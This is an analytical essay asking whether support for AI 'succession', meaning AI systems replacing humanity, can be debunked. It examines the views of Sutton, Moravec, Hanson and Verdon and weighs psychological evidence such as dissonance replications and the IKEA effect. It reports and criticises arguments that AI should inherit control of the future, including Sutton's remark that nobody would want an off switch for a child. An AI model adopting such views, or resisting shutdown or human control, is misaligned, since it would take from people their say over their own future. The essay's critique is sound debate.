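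Kulveit expects the pull towards succession to grow stronger as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can) gets closer, and to be strongest among people whose social circles are closest to its development. This is plausible, because a clash between your work and your conscience is easier to live with when the consequences seem a century away.

But only the tension between a person's work and their conscience is specific to builders. The other four affect anyone who takes AI seriously, including people who spend their lives trying to stop it. Successionism also relieves only some kinds of worry. A researcher who fears that AI will replace humans with something cruel or worthless won't be comforted by the idea that a worthy successor would be good, unless she also believes that her company is building one.

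The bigger difficulty is that builders have other ways to feel better. Kulveit lists several, such as the thought that it is better if "the good guys" develop AGI, or that the risk isn't very high, and accepts that successionism is a less common result. So the account explains why builders would end up believing something comforting, but not why a few of them end up believing this. If successionism had never caught on and everyone had settled for the thought that the risk is low, the account would have fitted just as well. (One commenter replied that a very similar essay could target AI safety.)

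Sun's interviews give some idea of how AI builders reassure themselves about their work. Sun interviewed researchers at the leading companies off the record, asking why they were building something that they expected to destroy many jobs and that some believed might kill everybody, and whether this felt dissonant. Sun told 80,000 Hours that the more common answer was that ending disease, making goods cheap for everyone and eliminating demeaning work would be worth it. Many also thought that somebody would build it anyway, so they might as well take part, try to make it safer and secure their own finances. Fewer were indifferent to whether humans stay in charge or preferred that they didn't.

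These answers fit Kulveit's claim that builders feel a tension and have found ways to live with it. Sun gives no counts, though, and knew some of the researchers as friends or acquaintances. The researchers' answers also may not be their real reasons for continuing.

The writer David Price and Jaron Lanier have offered more personal explanations, guessing that the wish for succession comes from resentment or that some people grew up identifying with the machines in films. Either guess could be true of somebody, but neither should count for much without comparisons between successionists and other people. Nobody seems to have checked whether successionists are more resentful than their colleagues, and millions of people saw the same films without taking the machines' side.

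### What the dissonance experiments found

Kulveit's account relies on the idea that people change their beliefs to relieve dissonance. The psychologist Leon Festinger set out this theory in 1957 and tested it with James Carlsmith in 1959. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks. Festinger and Carlsmith then offered some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, the students who got $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good enough excuse for a lie, so it left little conflict to resolve. The students who got $1 had no such excuse, and reduced the conflict by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

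This makes the theory harder to use against today's AI builders. Sun mentions $100 million pay packages for researchers whom rival companies want to poach. Someone paid that much has an excellent excuse for doing work they have doubts about, so they should feel less need to decide that the work is good. On this reasoning, a badly paid academic would feel more pressure to change their mind.

Later experimenters mostly varied choice instead of money. They had students write an essay against their own opinion, telling some to do it and reminding others that they could refuse. Students who could have refused have no one else to blame for the essay, so they should change their minds more.

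Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment that had found an enormous effect with only ten students in each group. At most of the laboratories, students gave their opinion of a tuition increase at least a week beforehand, and then wrote arguments either in favour of it or about other matters that a university committee might look into. (Two laboratories used a different unpopular policy.) After exclusions, the main analysis covered 3,822 students, with these average results:

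| What the students did | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change in support | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy on instruction | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Wrote about other matters, free to refuse | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Being able to refuse made no detectable difference, although the students who had that choice felt much freer. Arguing for the policy moved students about half a point further toward it on a nine-point scale than writing about something else did, but they remained firmly opposed.

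Discomfort may not have caused even this small shift. Students who argued against their own opinion did feel more conflicted, as Festinger would have expected. But among those who had been free to refuse, the students who felt worst were the least favourable to the policy, and a statistical check found no sign that discomfort had driven the change. The students may instead have persuaded themselves a little by thinking up arguments. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this because they didn't design the study to examine the role of feelings. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentary on the result, Sleegers (2024) says the result raises substantial concerns about the reliability of the whole method.

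This doesn't prove that dissonance has no effect on AI builders. The replication didn't repeat the 1959 experiment, which used money, and a career is a far bigger commitment than five minutes of writing about tuition fees. But a critic can't treat it as settled psychology that people who do something they disapprove of will come to approve of it.

Self-persuasion is a more promising explanation, and it doesn't require guilt. A founder who spends years telling recruits and investors how wonderful AI will be may well come to believe it more strongly. But the usual pitch is that AI will cure diseases and make people rich. Believing that would make someone optimistic about humanity's future with AI, which is different from wanting AI to replace us.

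### How well the explanation fits the people

The causal premise is true only if flattery or relief is the main basis of successionism. It has some support, because the belief is convenient for people who build AI and seems to cluster among them. The guests at Faggella's symposium included people from several leading AI companies, and Sun heard similar views from prominent figures in the field.

The clustering of pro-succession views among AI builders is less certain than it looks, because journalists mostly ask people in AI what they think about AI taking over. Critch's estimates cover only that profession, so they give no comparison with other groups. If the clustering is real, the belief may have led people into the career, since a teenager who dreams of machines that will outgrow us has an obvious reason to go into AI.

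Most builders evidently don't want succession. Even if Critch's two groups don't overlap, they make up only 15% of AI professionals, so at least 85% are under the same pressures without welcoming extinction. Flattery or relief could still be behind most cases of successionism, just as smoking causes most lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. But something would have to distinguish the few builders who are affected, and it might be an argument they found convincing.

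The taboo on the view also weakens the prestige explanation, since people don't usually seek prestige through opinions that can cost them a job, as Druggan's apparently did, or that they will share only anonymously. It hardly weakens the relief explanation, because a belief can be comforting even if you never mention it.

The view's history is a problem for both explanations. Moravec was publishing on mind uploading by 1978, when there was little glory in the field. Sun recounts from a biography of DeepMind's founder that even around 2010 the AI company struggled to raise money, because investors thought building superintelligence was crazy. People in an obscure field might be more attracted to a grand story about its importance, so private pride could still have played a part. But builders had little reason to feel guilty about the robots of the 1970s, so relief from guilt is a poor explanation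 of how the idea began. It might be a better explanation of why people adopt the idea now, which is Kulveit's main interest.

The strongest objection to the relief explanation is that builders have a safer way to ease their consciences. They can say "better us than them", even to their parents. Successionism also eases the conscience, but it puts their reputation and perhaps their job at risk. Someone who only wanted to feel better would choose the safer excuse, as most builders seem to. Those who choose successionism anyway probably see something else in it, whether a good argument, a bad one or a picture of the future that moves them. One of Sun's contacts was more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

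Pride and relief probably contribute to successionism, and either may be the main basis for some people's belief in it, but nobody has shown that this holds for successionists in general. Even a moderate chance that a conviction came from a process that doesn't track the truth should still weaken it, though any figure for that chance would currently be a guess.

### What a survey would have to find

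A survey could replace much of this guesswork. Respondents would have to answer anonymously and say whether succession would be good, not just how likely it is. The survey would also need a comparison group of similar people who don't build AI, such as computer scientists in other fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of builders and 2% of the comparison group said succession would be good. The builders' work might then explain the difference, which is about four in five of the builders who favour succession. If 8% of the comparison group agreed, the builders' work could explain only about one in five.

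A gap between the groups would not by itself show that pride or guilt explains the builders' views. Researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined an AI company and again a few years later, to see whether the job changed their minds or whether successionists were more likely to take it. They should also survey people who know the systems just as well but have less at stake, such as academics who study them. If these people came to favour succession as often as the builders did, knowledge of AI would look like a better explanation than pride or guilt.

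To confirm the relief explanation, the survey would have to show that successionism is most common among builders who think their work is dangerous and have no other excuse for doing it. Those builders should also feel less troubled after adopting the view. If most successionists had never worried about AI, relief could not explain why they hold the view.

If builders favour succession for the prestige, we should see a different pattern. They should prefer their own company's system as a successor to an equally good one from a rival. Researchers should also be keener on succession than the accountants and recruiters at the same companies, who move in the same social circles but can't expect to be remembered for creating humanity's heirs.

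## Is it parental pride in minds we have made?

Some people who welcome succession talk about AI systems as children to be proud of. A parent's pride is mostly about the child, unlike a builder's self-interested wish for prestige or a clear conscience.

Moravec has described robots as our children for decades. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that the machines of the time needed "the parental care and hovering attention of any newborn", and that humanity would one day find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he explains why robots would count as our progeny. We inherit some of what we are through DNA and the rest through culture, which passes from mind to mind by example, language and books. Culture is already by far the larger part, measured as information. Robots that learn our skills and take on our values would carry it forward without our bodies,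 so we can view them as "the children of our minds". In 1995, a Wired journalist suggested to Moravec that this would be our demise. According to Elon University's database of old predictions, he replied that the robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

Sutton is more tentative. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says it is "our choice" whether to call AI systems our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to decide that they are not us and be horrified. Sutton has also asked whether anyone would want an off switch for a child.

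In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He defines a person's genes as whatever parts of that person shape their behaviour and that of their descendants, and on that definition most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Hanson argues that we are building AIs to value laughter, friendship, law and democracy, and that they will tend to build the next AIs the same way.

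### Overrating what we make

A debunker can explain the wish for AI successors by two familiar feelings. Evolution made us care intensely about our children, and we can feel the same care for pets and dolls. We also get attached to things we have made. A builder who feels either of these towards an AI system might mistake the feeling for insight into how much the system deserves to inherit the future. If builders would think any machine they built was a fit heir, as Kahane's doting mother admires anything her son does, their enthusiasm is no evidence that a particular machine is fit.

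Psychologists have studied the second feeling, attachment to what we make, mostly with furniture and paper. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) gave some of 52 students a plain black storage box to assemble and gave the rest the same box ready-made. The students then bid for the box under rules that gave them no reason to bid above or below what it was worth to them. Those who had assembled it bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents.

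In another experiment, people folded origami frogs and cranes and bid 23 cents for their own work. Other people bid 5 cents for the same frogs and cranes, and 27 cents for ones that experts had folded. The debunker needs more than this, because people can pay extra for their own crane while knowing it's a bad one. Norton and colleagues also asked 14 students who had made cranes to guess what the average student would bid for them. They guessed 21 cents, slightly more than their own average bid of 19. They seem to have thought the cranes were worth what they bid, though 14 people is a small sample.

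Norton and colleagues conclude that the IKEA effect, in which effort makes us value a thing more, occurs only when we complete the thing. People who built a small Lego model bid twice as much for it as for their partner's, but the gap was no longer statistically significant among people who had to take their model apart again. The effect also disappeared when people failed to finish assembling a box. This is a problem for the debunker, since nobody has finished building humanity's successor. The effect might make researchers too fond of an AI model they have just released, but it's a poor explanation of why Moravec loved machines that were decades away.

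*The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017), by other researchers, supports the original result and attributes the effect to a feeling of ownership. Mochon, Norton and Ariely (2012), in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, attribute it to a feeling of competence. If competence is the cause, the makers are admiring themselves, which is the builder's pride discussed in the previous section.

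The most useful replication for judging AI builders is a failed one, *MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022). Each participant built one of two investment portfolios from instructions and then put a value on both. People felt more attached to the portfolio they had built, but they valued it only 0.14% more than the other, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and they were no more optimistic about its risks and returns. So attachment doesn't have to distort judgment. It may have been easy to resist here because a portfolio is only worth the money it will bring in and participants had the same information about both. Nobody can look up what a successor to humanity would be worth, so affection has more room to influence the estimate.

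The stakes in these experiments were far smaller than the fate of a species. Participants were deciding what to pay for something they might take home, and the premium on a box was 30 cents. A researcher who overrates an AI system by the same proportion might think it a better programmer than it is. To conclude that it should also decide humanity's future, the researcher would need a further belief about what makes a good successor, which the IKEA effect doesn't supply.

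### Would an alien heir do?

Moravec's longer writings show little parental pride. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) does say that humanity may have produced "a worthy successor". But in the same essay he proposes to deny robots the vote, build the law into their minds and tax their companies to pay for everyone's retirement. He expects "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers can build them to enjoy it. He cites worker insects and "self-sacrificing mothers" as examples of such creatures in nature. On Earth, the robots take the role of the parent, and they escape our rules only in space.

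Moravec also seems to want to become one of his mind children, which isn't something parents usually want. In *The Universal Robot*, he worries about humans who stay behind on Earth while their brilliant progeny explain new discoveries to them in baby talk. He then asks whether we might join in, and describes a robot surgeon moving your mind into a computer layer by layer. In the Wired interview, he added that robots are much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a more recent dinner in Silicon Valley where the host marvelled that the guests belonged to the last generation that would have to think about biological reproduction, because they could upload their minds instead. This sounds more like a wish not to die than like parental love.

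Sutton presents pride as the conclusion of an argument. He tells Patel that the universe has gone from dust to stars, then to planets and to life, and is now producing designed things, so we should be proud. The summary of his talk *The future of AI* follows the same order: if AI is the inevitable next step for the universe, we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". A debunker can answer that the pride came first and the cosmic history afterwards, and reading interviews won't settle which it was.

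It would help to ask successionists whether they would still welcome a successor that came from somewhere else. Suppose it is exactly as capable, conscious and kind as the one they hope for, and they know it just as well, but a rival company built it. Or suppose its design came from an alien civilisation that died out long ago, so no human had any part in it.

| Your own | A rival's | Aliens' | What the welcome seems to rest on |
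|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Attachment to your own creation |
| Yes | Yes | No | Kinship with whatever humanity makes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The successor's qualities, or a bias that has nothing to do with parenthood |

The conditions matter when asking people which successors they would accept, because a builder who trusts only her own company's system may simply know more about how it works, and someone who rejects an alien heir may be imagining an invasion. Asking builders whether they would mind if nobody ever found out that they had built the successor would separate parents from glory-seekers, since a parent could live with that.

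Nobody seems to have put these questions to AI builders, but some of them have more or less answered. Faggella wants consciousness to continue, and aliens could carry it on. Utilitarians who count only wellbeing have no reason to care who made the beings that enjoy it. The researcher in New York who accepted human extinction because AI had learned from human writing would presumably turn the aliens down. Hanson probably would too. He tells us not to fear AIs because they are not "co-existing competing aliens", and he allows that it might make sense to back your own side against a rival that already exists.

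Sutton's case is less clear. He thinks large language models, the kind of AI that the biggest companies have bet on, are a dead end, and he has started a company to build something else. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, an investor asked whether humans would become irrelevant if the company succeeded. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton said, and suggested that the language models might be the ones at risk. This could be parental pride leading him to disparage other developers' AI. But Sutton has argued at length that these models have no real goals and can't learn from experience, so he wouldn't accept that a rival successor built on them was equally capable. He also doesn't mention who builds the machines when he argues for succession.

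On this evidence, none of the view's most prominent defenders hold it mainly out of pride in their own creations. A few may well hold it mainly out of kinship with humanity's machines in general, but they say so openly and offer that kinship as a reason.

### Is kinship a reason or a bias?

Most people think that parents are allowed to care more about their own children than about strangers' children, and that something is wrong with parents who don't. Philosophers call this greater concern partiality. If it is justified, parental feeling responds to a real fact, that the child is yours, so it isn't simply an off-track process.

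A doting mother may love her son more than other people's children, but she is wrong to infer from this that what he does is admirable. If he enters a piano competition, she can cheer for him but can't be on the jury, because kinship is a reason to care about him and not evidence that he plays well. Similarly, even if AI systems were our children in every sense that matters, that would only support treating them well and taking an interest in how their lives go. We would still need other grounds for believing that they would make good rulers.

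A successionist could reply that we don't have to choose our successors for their fitness. People leave the family business to a daughter without checking whether a stranger would run it better, and they don't think this is a mistake. Perhaps humanity may likewise leave the future to its own kin. I think this is the best use of the parental comparison, but it works only if AI systems are our kin, and closer kin than the other candidates.

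Human children could also be our successors, and they inherit our culture as well as our DNA. Hanson's wide definition of genes therefore puts AIs at most on a level with them, and gives us no reason to prefer AIs. Hanson adds that natural selection favours instincts for backing your descendants, however strange they are, so that fighting them would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". But natural selection also favours many things we have good reason not to do, so it doesn't settle what we should want.

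Hanson's argument also depends on AIs keeping the values we give them. *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, an essay on Hanson's view, reconstructs it as a charge of arbitrary favouritism, in which people fear future AIs more than future humans even though AIs are no likelier to murder everyone or make the future worthless. As the essay points out, the charge depends on that last claim being true. If AIs are likelier to do these things, fearing them more is not arbitrary.

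Sutton's version has a different problem, because it lets us choose whether AIs are our kin. If we could just as reasonably decide that they are not our offspring, their being our offspring can't be what makes succession good. Adoption shows that chosen kinship can be real, and adoptive parents owe their children as much as other parents do. But they take on that obligation only when they adopt. Humanity is still deciding whether to regard AIs as its offspring, so it is as free to decide against it as people considering adoption are.

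Attachment could also come from knowing a particular AI well. *Alignment and Succession* imagines someone in the future who finds their AI so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that they would rather have it as a descendant than have biological children. This person might be fooling themselves, but unlike the doting mother, they are at least responding to qualities the AI seems to have. They are also choosing only for themselves, so other people can still have children.

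### Other people's children

Patel granted Sutton that AI successors would be our kin, but replied that we could still have reason to worry about handing them power. Nazis were humans too, Patel said, and we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have little say in how the world goes anyway, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel said that a Russian under the tsar might have felt the same, but should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted.

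Patel also used the comparison with parenthood to argue against Sutton. Sensible parents don't plan their children's whole careers, but they try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, so that they will behave decently if they ever get power. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone agrees on. Patel thought not, but said this has never stopped people from giving their children a good education. A parent who took no interest in how the child turned out because moral philosophy is unfinished would be a bad parent.

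We would be horrified by an off switch for a child because the child has a life to lose. If an AI system also has a life to lose, that is a serious reason not to switch it off casually. But it is safe to raise children without an off switch partly because no child can overpower everyone else. Children start out weak, take many years to grow up, and then live among millions of equals under the same laws. If one of them becomes dangerous, the others can stop him.

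Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton told a conference in 2023 that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that we might think of some of them as citizens. Citizenship fits the parental picture quite well. But in the same session Sutton suggested that AI systems might eventually become our successors, which is a very different position from that of a citizen with one vote among many.

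Moravec's comparison with a new generation fails at the same point. Each generation replaces the one before, but its members come from nearly every family. They join their parents' world, live alongside them for decades, and leave room for one another. AI successors would come from a few companies and would replace other people's children as well as their makers' own.

Moravec answered that nobody would be forced. People would buy a housecleaning robot if they wanted one, then a cleverer one, and so on. Sutton likewise told Patel that change should be voluntary. But a family that never bought a robot would lose its say in the future along with the families that did. Parents don't need their neighbours' permission to have a baby, because the baby won't take over from the neighbours' children. A successor to humanity would take over from everyone's children, and the people who want to build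 one so far haven't asked for other people's permission.

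## Does it come from faith in technological progress?

Some successionists don't think they need anyone's permission, because they believe the universe has always been heading towards machine intelligence. Sutton describes the history of the cosmos this way, as a progression from dust to designed things, and effective accelerationism turned the idea into a movement. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's launch to a May 2022 tweet, and Verdon set out the reasoning that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

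Belief in a cosmic direction is a grand form of faith in progress. People may also rely on the everyday rule of thumb that new technology usually turns out well, or on the much older religious hope that history will end in salvation. Any of these could lead someone to welcome AI successors without examining what those successors would be like.

### The argument from physics

Verdon starts from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studied how matter organises itself when energy flows through it. The argument goes roughly like this:

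1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, or disorder. England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at this.
3. Life is good at it, intelligent life is better, and a capitalist civilisation is better still.
4. Most free energy lies beyond our solar system, and minds will have to leave biology behind to spread that far.
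5. So we should speed the process up.

England's own claim is more modest. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a collection of particles at a steady temperature while some outside force keeps doing work on it. They ask whether it is likelier to end up in arrangement A or arrangement B after a given time. Their answer, slightly simplified, is

ln(P_A / P_B) = ln(Ω_A / Ω_B) + ln(R_A / R_B) + (Ψ_A − Ψ_B) − (Φ_A − Φ_B)

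where, for each arrangement:

- P is the probability of ending up there.
- Ω is the number of microscopic ways to be there, which is larger for disordered arrangements.
- R is the chance of going back to the start in the same amount of time, which is higher when there are fewer barriers to cross.
- Ψ is the average heat given off on the way, divided by the temperature.
- Φ is a correction for how much that heat varies.

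Verdon's argument relies on Ψ. Other things being equal, matter is more likely to end up in an arrangement if it gives off more heat on the way there.

Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three equal dips, with a barrier on either side. Left alone, it is as likely to hop left as right. They then make the left-hand dip and its barrier rise and fall together, so that hopping back is no easier or harder than before. When that barrier is at its lowest, the particle is more likely to hop left, and each hop to the left gives off heat. The odds at that moment favor left by about 150 to 1 if the barriers are normally ten times the thermal energy, and by about 22,000 to 1 if they are normally twenty times. So giving off more heat can go with exponentially better odds, but it does here only because Perunov and colleagues kept everything else equal.

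Verdon's claim about the universe leaves out that condition. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that accepts England's mathematics, shows how much this matters by comparing Earth with Mercury. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total and turns it into heat just as thoroughly, without any life. An Earth covered in bare rock would do much the same. Whether a planet produces life depends on the details of its chemistry, which affect the other terms in the equation, and the essay argues that nobody could calculate those terms for a whole planet.

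The word "exponentially" can also mislead. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), a physics review, explains that a process that absorbs work is more likely than the same process in reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a different process. An egg is far more likely to smash than to unsmash, but that doesn't tell us whether it will smash or stay in its box. The review calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial". A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that England wrote in 2015 that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true".

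England's result also requires an outside source of energy. Earth has the Sun, but as far as anyone knows the universe has nothing outside it, so the result doesn't apply to the universe as a whole. And even if the universe did tend towards whatever makes the most entropy, life would be a poor way to make it, because throwing nutrients into a black hole makes more entropy than growing any number of generations of bacteria on them.

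### From what happens to what is good

Even if all the physics were right, it would show only which futures are likely, yet Verdon concludes that we should help bring them about. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* moves from prediction to goal in a single sentence, which says e/acc aims to "not only acknowledge" the physical process but also help it accelerate. Nothing before that sentence gives a reason to help. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil.

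It is also odd to ask people to help bring about an outcome that is certain. Gravity works whether or not anyone supports it. If we do have a choice, physics doesn't determine the outcome. According to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, e/acc supporters tend to answer this objection by saying it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. Expecting to lose may be a reason to give up, but it doesn't justify welcoming the outcome.

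Verdon gave a better reply in a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He said suffering is not an objective quantity in physics. He argued that pleasure and pain are rough signals of whether we are likely to survive, so we should measure survival directly, by how much free energy a civilisation captures to sustain itself and grow. He compared people who complain that this isn't human-centred enough to those who yelled at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre.

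But physics has no quantity for goodness either. If suffering doesn't count because it is missing from the equations, the value of survival doesn't count either. Others could check Galileo's claim about where the Earth is with a telescope, but no instrument could show that a civilisation is better because it uses more energy.

In his reply, Verdon tries to weaken our concern about pain by explaining what pain is for. That is itself a debunking argument, and it works at least as well against the wish to survive. Verdon told Hsu that we probably wouldn't be here if our ancestors hadn't had a bias towards passing on their genes. By that reasoning, we would value survival whether or not it was good, so the fact that we value it is no evidence that it is good.

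The newer measure avoids the problem with black holes because it counts only the energy a civilisation uses to keep going. But the equations don't distinguish civilisations from forest fires. Verdon chose to count only civilisations, presumably because he thinks civilisation is worth having. Someone else could just as well count only the energy that makes human lives go better.

It is unclear whether Verdon's belief rests on the physics or whether he found the physics afterwards. By 2026 he was also appealing to the neuroscientist Karl Friston and planning papers with people from Friston's lab, but a scientist with a promising idea would do this, and so would someone who had started from the conclusion.

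### A good record

Most people who are optimistic about AI have noticed that technology has made life better. Kulveit thinks this rule of thumb makes successionism more tempting, but calls it broadly successful. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists problems and the inventions that dealt with them: starvation and the Green Revolution, darkness and electric light, pandemics and vaccines. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that about 98% of a technology's economic value goes to people other than its creators.

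Belief in medical progress responds to the facts, so this rule is not an off-track process. If vaccines had killed more people than they saved, far fewer people would hold that belief. A critic who treats it as mere superstition is ignoring a lot of evidence.

However, the evidence is about technologies that people used. So many of those turned out well because people bought what helped them and stopped buying what didn't, and governments could ban popular products that proved harmful, such as leaded petrol. This depends on people being able to change their minds. After succession they couldn't, so we would lose much of what made the record good.

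Horses had a good record with technology too. For centuries, better harnesses, roads and carriages gave people more reasons to keep them. Then people invented engines that could do the horses' work. Someone who studied the trend just before then would have confidently, and wrongly, predicted that it would continue.

The record is even less useful for judging the risk of extinction. Nobody would be left to look back on a technology that had killed everyone, so the record would contain no extinctions whether past inventions were safe or we were just lucky.

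The record of technological progress can't show whether succession would be good, just as Yeo's faulty test kit couldn't show who was sick. Humans have never handed their future to anyone else, so the history of electric light would look the same whether doing so would be wonderful or terrible. The record does give some support to a different belief, that people often fear new technology too much and that AI will probably be good for us. But expecting humans to benefit from AI is hardly a reason to want them replaced.

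### Optimists who want humans in charge

If faith in technology made people want AI successors, Andreessen should want them. He thinks advancing technology is one of the most virtuous things anyone can do, that we should drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", and that preventing AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder. He names Verdon among his "patron saints", along with Nick Land, the British philosopher who inspired much of accelerationism.

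Yet Andreessen insists that humans will always be technology's masters and that "all the machines work for us". He calls people the ultimate resource and wants at least 50 billion of them. Someone who expected machines to inherit the future would have little reason to want so many humans. In June 2026 he still argued that AI would expand human abilities and not replace them, according to the summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026). His firm invests in AI and has a motive to reassure the public, but he has said much the same thing since 2023.

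Other technology enthusiasts worry more about AI, including Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He debates Verdon in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Buterin's alternative to e/acc, called d/acc, also favours acceleration, but more carefully, to avoid losing control of AI or letting a few people control it.

Land is the opposite case. *Future?* (2026), an article on Mind Matters, a site that defends human exceptionalism, quotes an Aeon essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê. Lê writes that Land finds joy in the idea that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" and is committed to knowing reality, not to making human life better. Land believes technology has a direction, but he doesn't need to believe it turns out well for people.

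So wanting succession neither requires nor follows from believing that technology is good for us. To want AI in our place, Andreessen would also have to believe that the growth of intelligence or consciousness matters whoever has it, and matters enough to outweigh humanity's claim to its own future. Verdon told Hsu that he wants a morality that is neutral about what minds are made of, but that neutrality doesn't by itself imply that machines should replace us rather than exist alongside us.

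Faith in progress might make that step easier to miss, because "progress" can mean either that human lives get better or that intelligence and energy use grow. For the last few centuries the two have mostly gone together, so people rarely had to say which they cared about. Succession could separate them, and someone who admired progress because it fed and healed people might keep admiring it out of habit after it stopped doing so.

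Faith in technological progress could plausibly mislead someone into wanting to hand the future to AI successors, and this would be easy to test. An interviewer could ask accelerationists to choose between a future with a thousand times more energy and no people, and one with modest growth and billions of people living well, and then ask them why. Those who pick the first and can defend it hold a view about value that the history of technology neither supports nor undermines. Those who hesitate, or say that it could never come to that, may have been treating that history as evidence about what is valuable.

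### The religious inheritance

Verdon is open about the religious side of e/acc. Vox reports that he has called it a "meta-religion", and the *Notes* refer to "having faith" in the process and following the "will of the universe". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he tells rival AI developers that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western inventors have for a thousand years drawn on a Christian hope of recovering the perfection that Adam lost. Medieval monks came to see practical crafts as a way to recover it, and Noble found the same hope among the people behind space travel, genetic engineering and AI.

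In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) breaks end-times stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds all six in stories about AI, including the warnings of people who fear it, and concludes that policymakers needn't worry much about those warnings.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The story of smallpox also includes a terrible disease, promises to end it, many deaths and a rescue by scientists, and smallpox did disappear. A pattern this loose fits many true stories as well as false ones. To discredit a belief about AI, Thelot would have to show that people hold it because it fits the pattern, and would keep holding it if the evidence changed.

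The Christian story is also a poor match for succession, because the people God saves in it are human. That suits transhumanists, but successionists who accept human extinction imagine a paradise without humans. Religion might explain why the story of succession feels grand and has to end well, but it doesn't explain why AIs should enjoy that ending instead of humans.

Verdon's advice to people who worry about AI is better evidence of faith. He told Hsu that we bring about the futures we think about, so people who dwell on disaster make it more likely, and that accelerationists have an evolutionary advantage because the world rewards optimists. These are reasons to be optimistic whether or not the optimism is justified. Confidence can sometimes be self-fulfilling, as it might be for a nervous athlete, but it can't turn a bad successor into a good one. Verdon's own example was a water bottle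 at the edge of a table, which makes an anxious person want to do something about it. That worry seems useful, since most people would move the bottle.

### Whether humans should survive

Verdon's recent remarks are milder than his reputation. In the Manifold interview, he said he wants a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither humans nor AIs are parasites on the other, and that he is trying to avoid a war between them. He hopes AI will give people longer, healthier lives, and he wants everybody to be "in control of their own fate". When Hsu asked whether e/acc's goal was to capture energy rather than to make apes happy, Verdon agreed, but added that this "doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind". He thought biology still had a lot of unexplored potential.

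These remarks count against the idea that Verdon wants humanity gone. But he also told Hsu that humans who stay as they are will become less fit and die out, while others will change their genes, merge with machines or give way to "pure synthetics" with no tie to humans. He expects all of these to happen and said he is "at peace" with them. When Hsu remarked that something would have gone very wrong if an "ape-like thing" were still in charge in the far future, Verdon didn't object.

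So Verdon hopes that people will do well, but doesn't seem to think the future has to include them. He may have softened since 2022, or he may have been choosing his words for a documentary for the general public. When asked for a nightmare scenario, he described a world government that uses a single AI to control everyone, and said he would rather die than let it happen. He was much calmer about people who refuse to accelerate, saying "You just get faded out, right?"

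## Is it resignation to a competition that seems unstoppable?

It is easier to feel calm about people getting "faded out" if nobody could have prevented it. Companies and countries are racing to build more capable AI, and many people think nobody can make them all stop and that AI will therefore end up in charge whatever anyone wants. Some also say we should be pleased about this. A debunker will suspect that they only came to welcome the outcome after they had given up on preventing it.

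### Sutton's four steps

Sutton set out the forecast in the interview with Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

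Sutton concludes that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. But if augmented humans are people who have improved their minds with machines and still decide their own future, humanity would have changed without handing control to anyone else. Many people who want humans to stay in charge could accept that.

Sutton calls the four steps "clear and sure to happen". But if you gave each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all four would be only 66%. That is high enough to take succession very seriously, but few people would call it inevitable.

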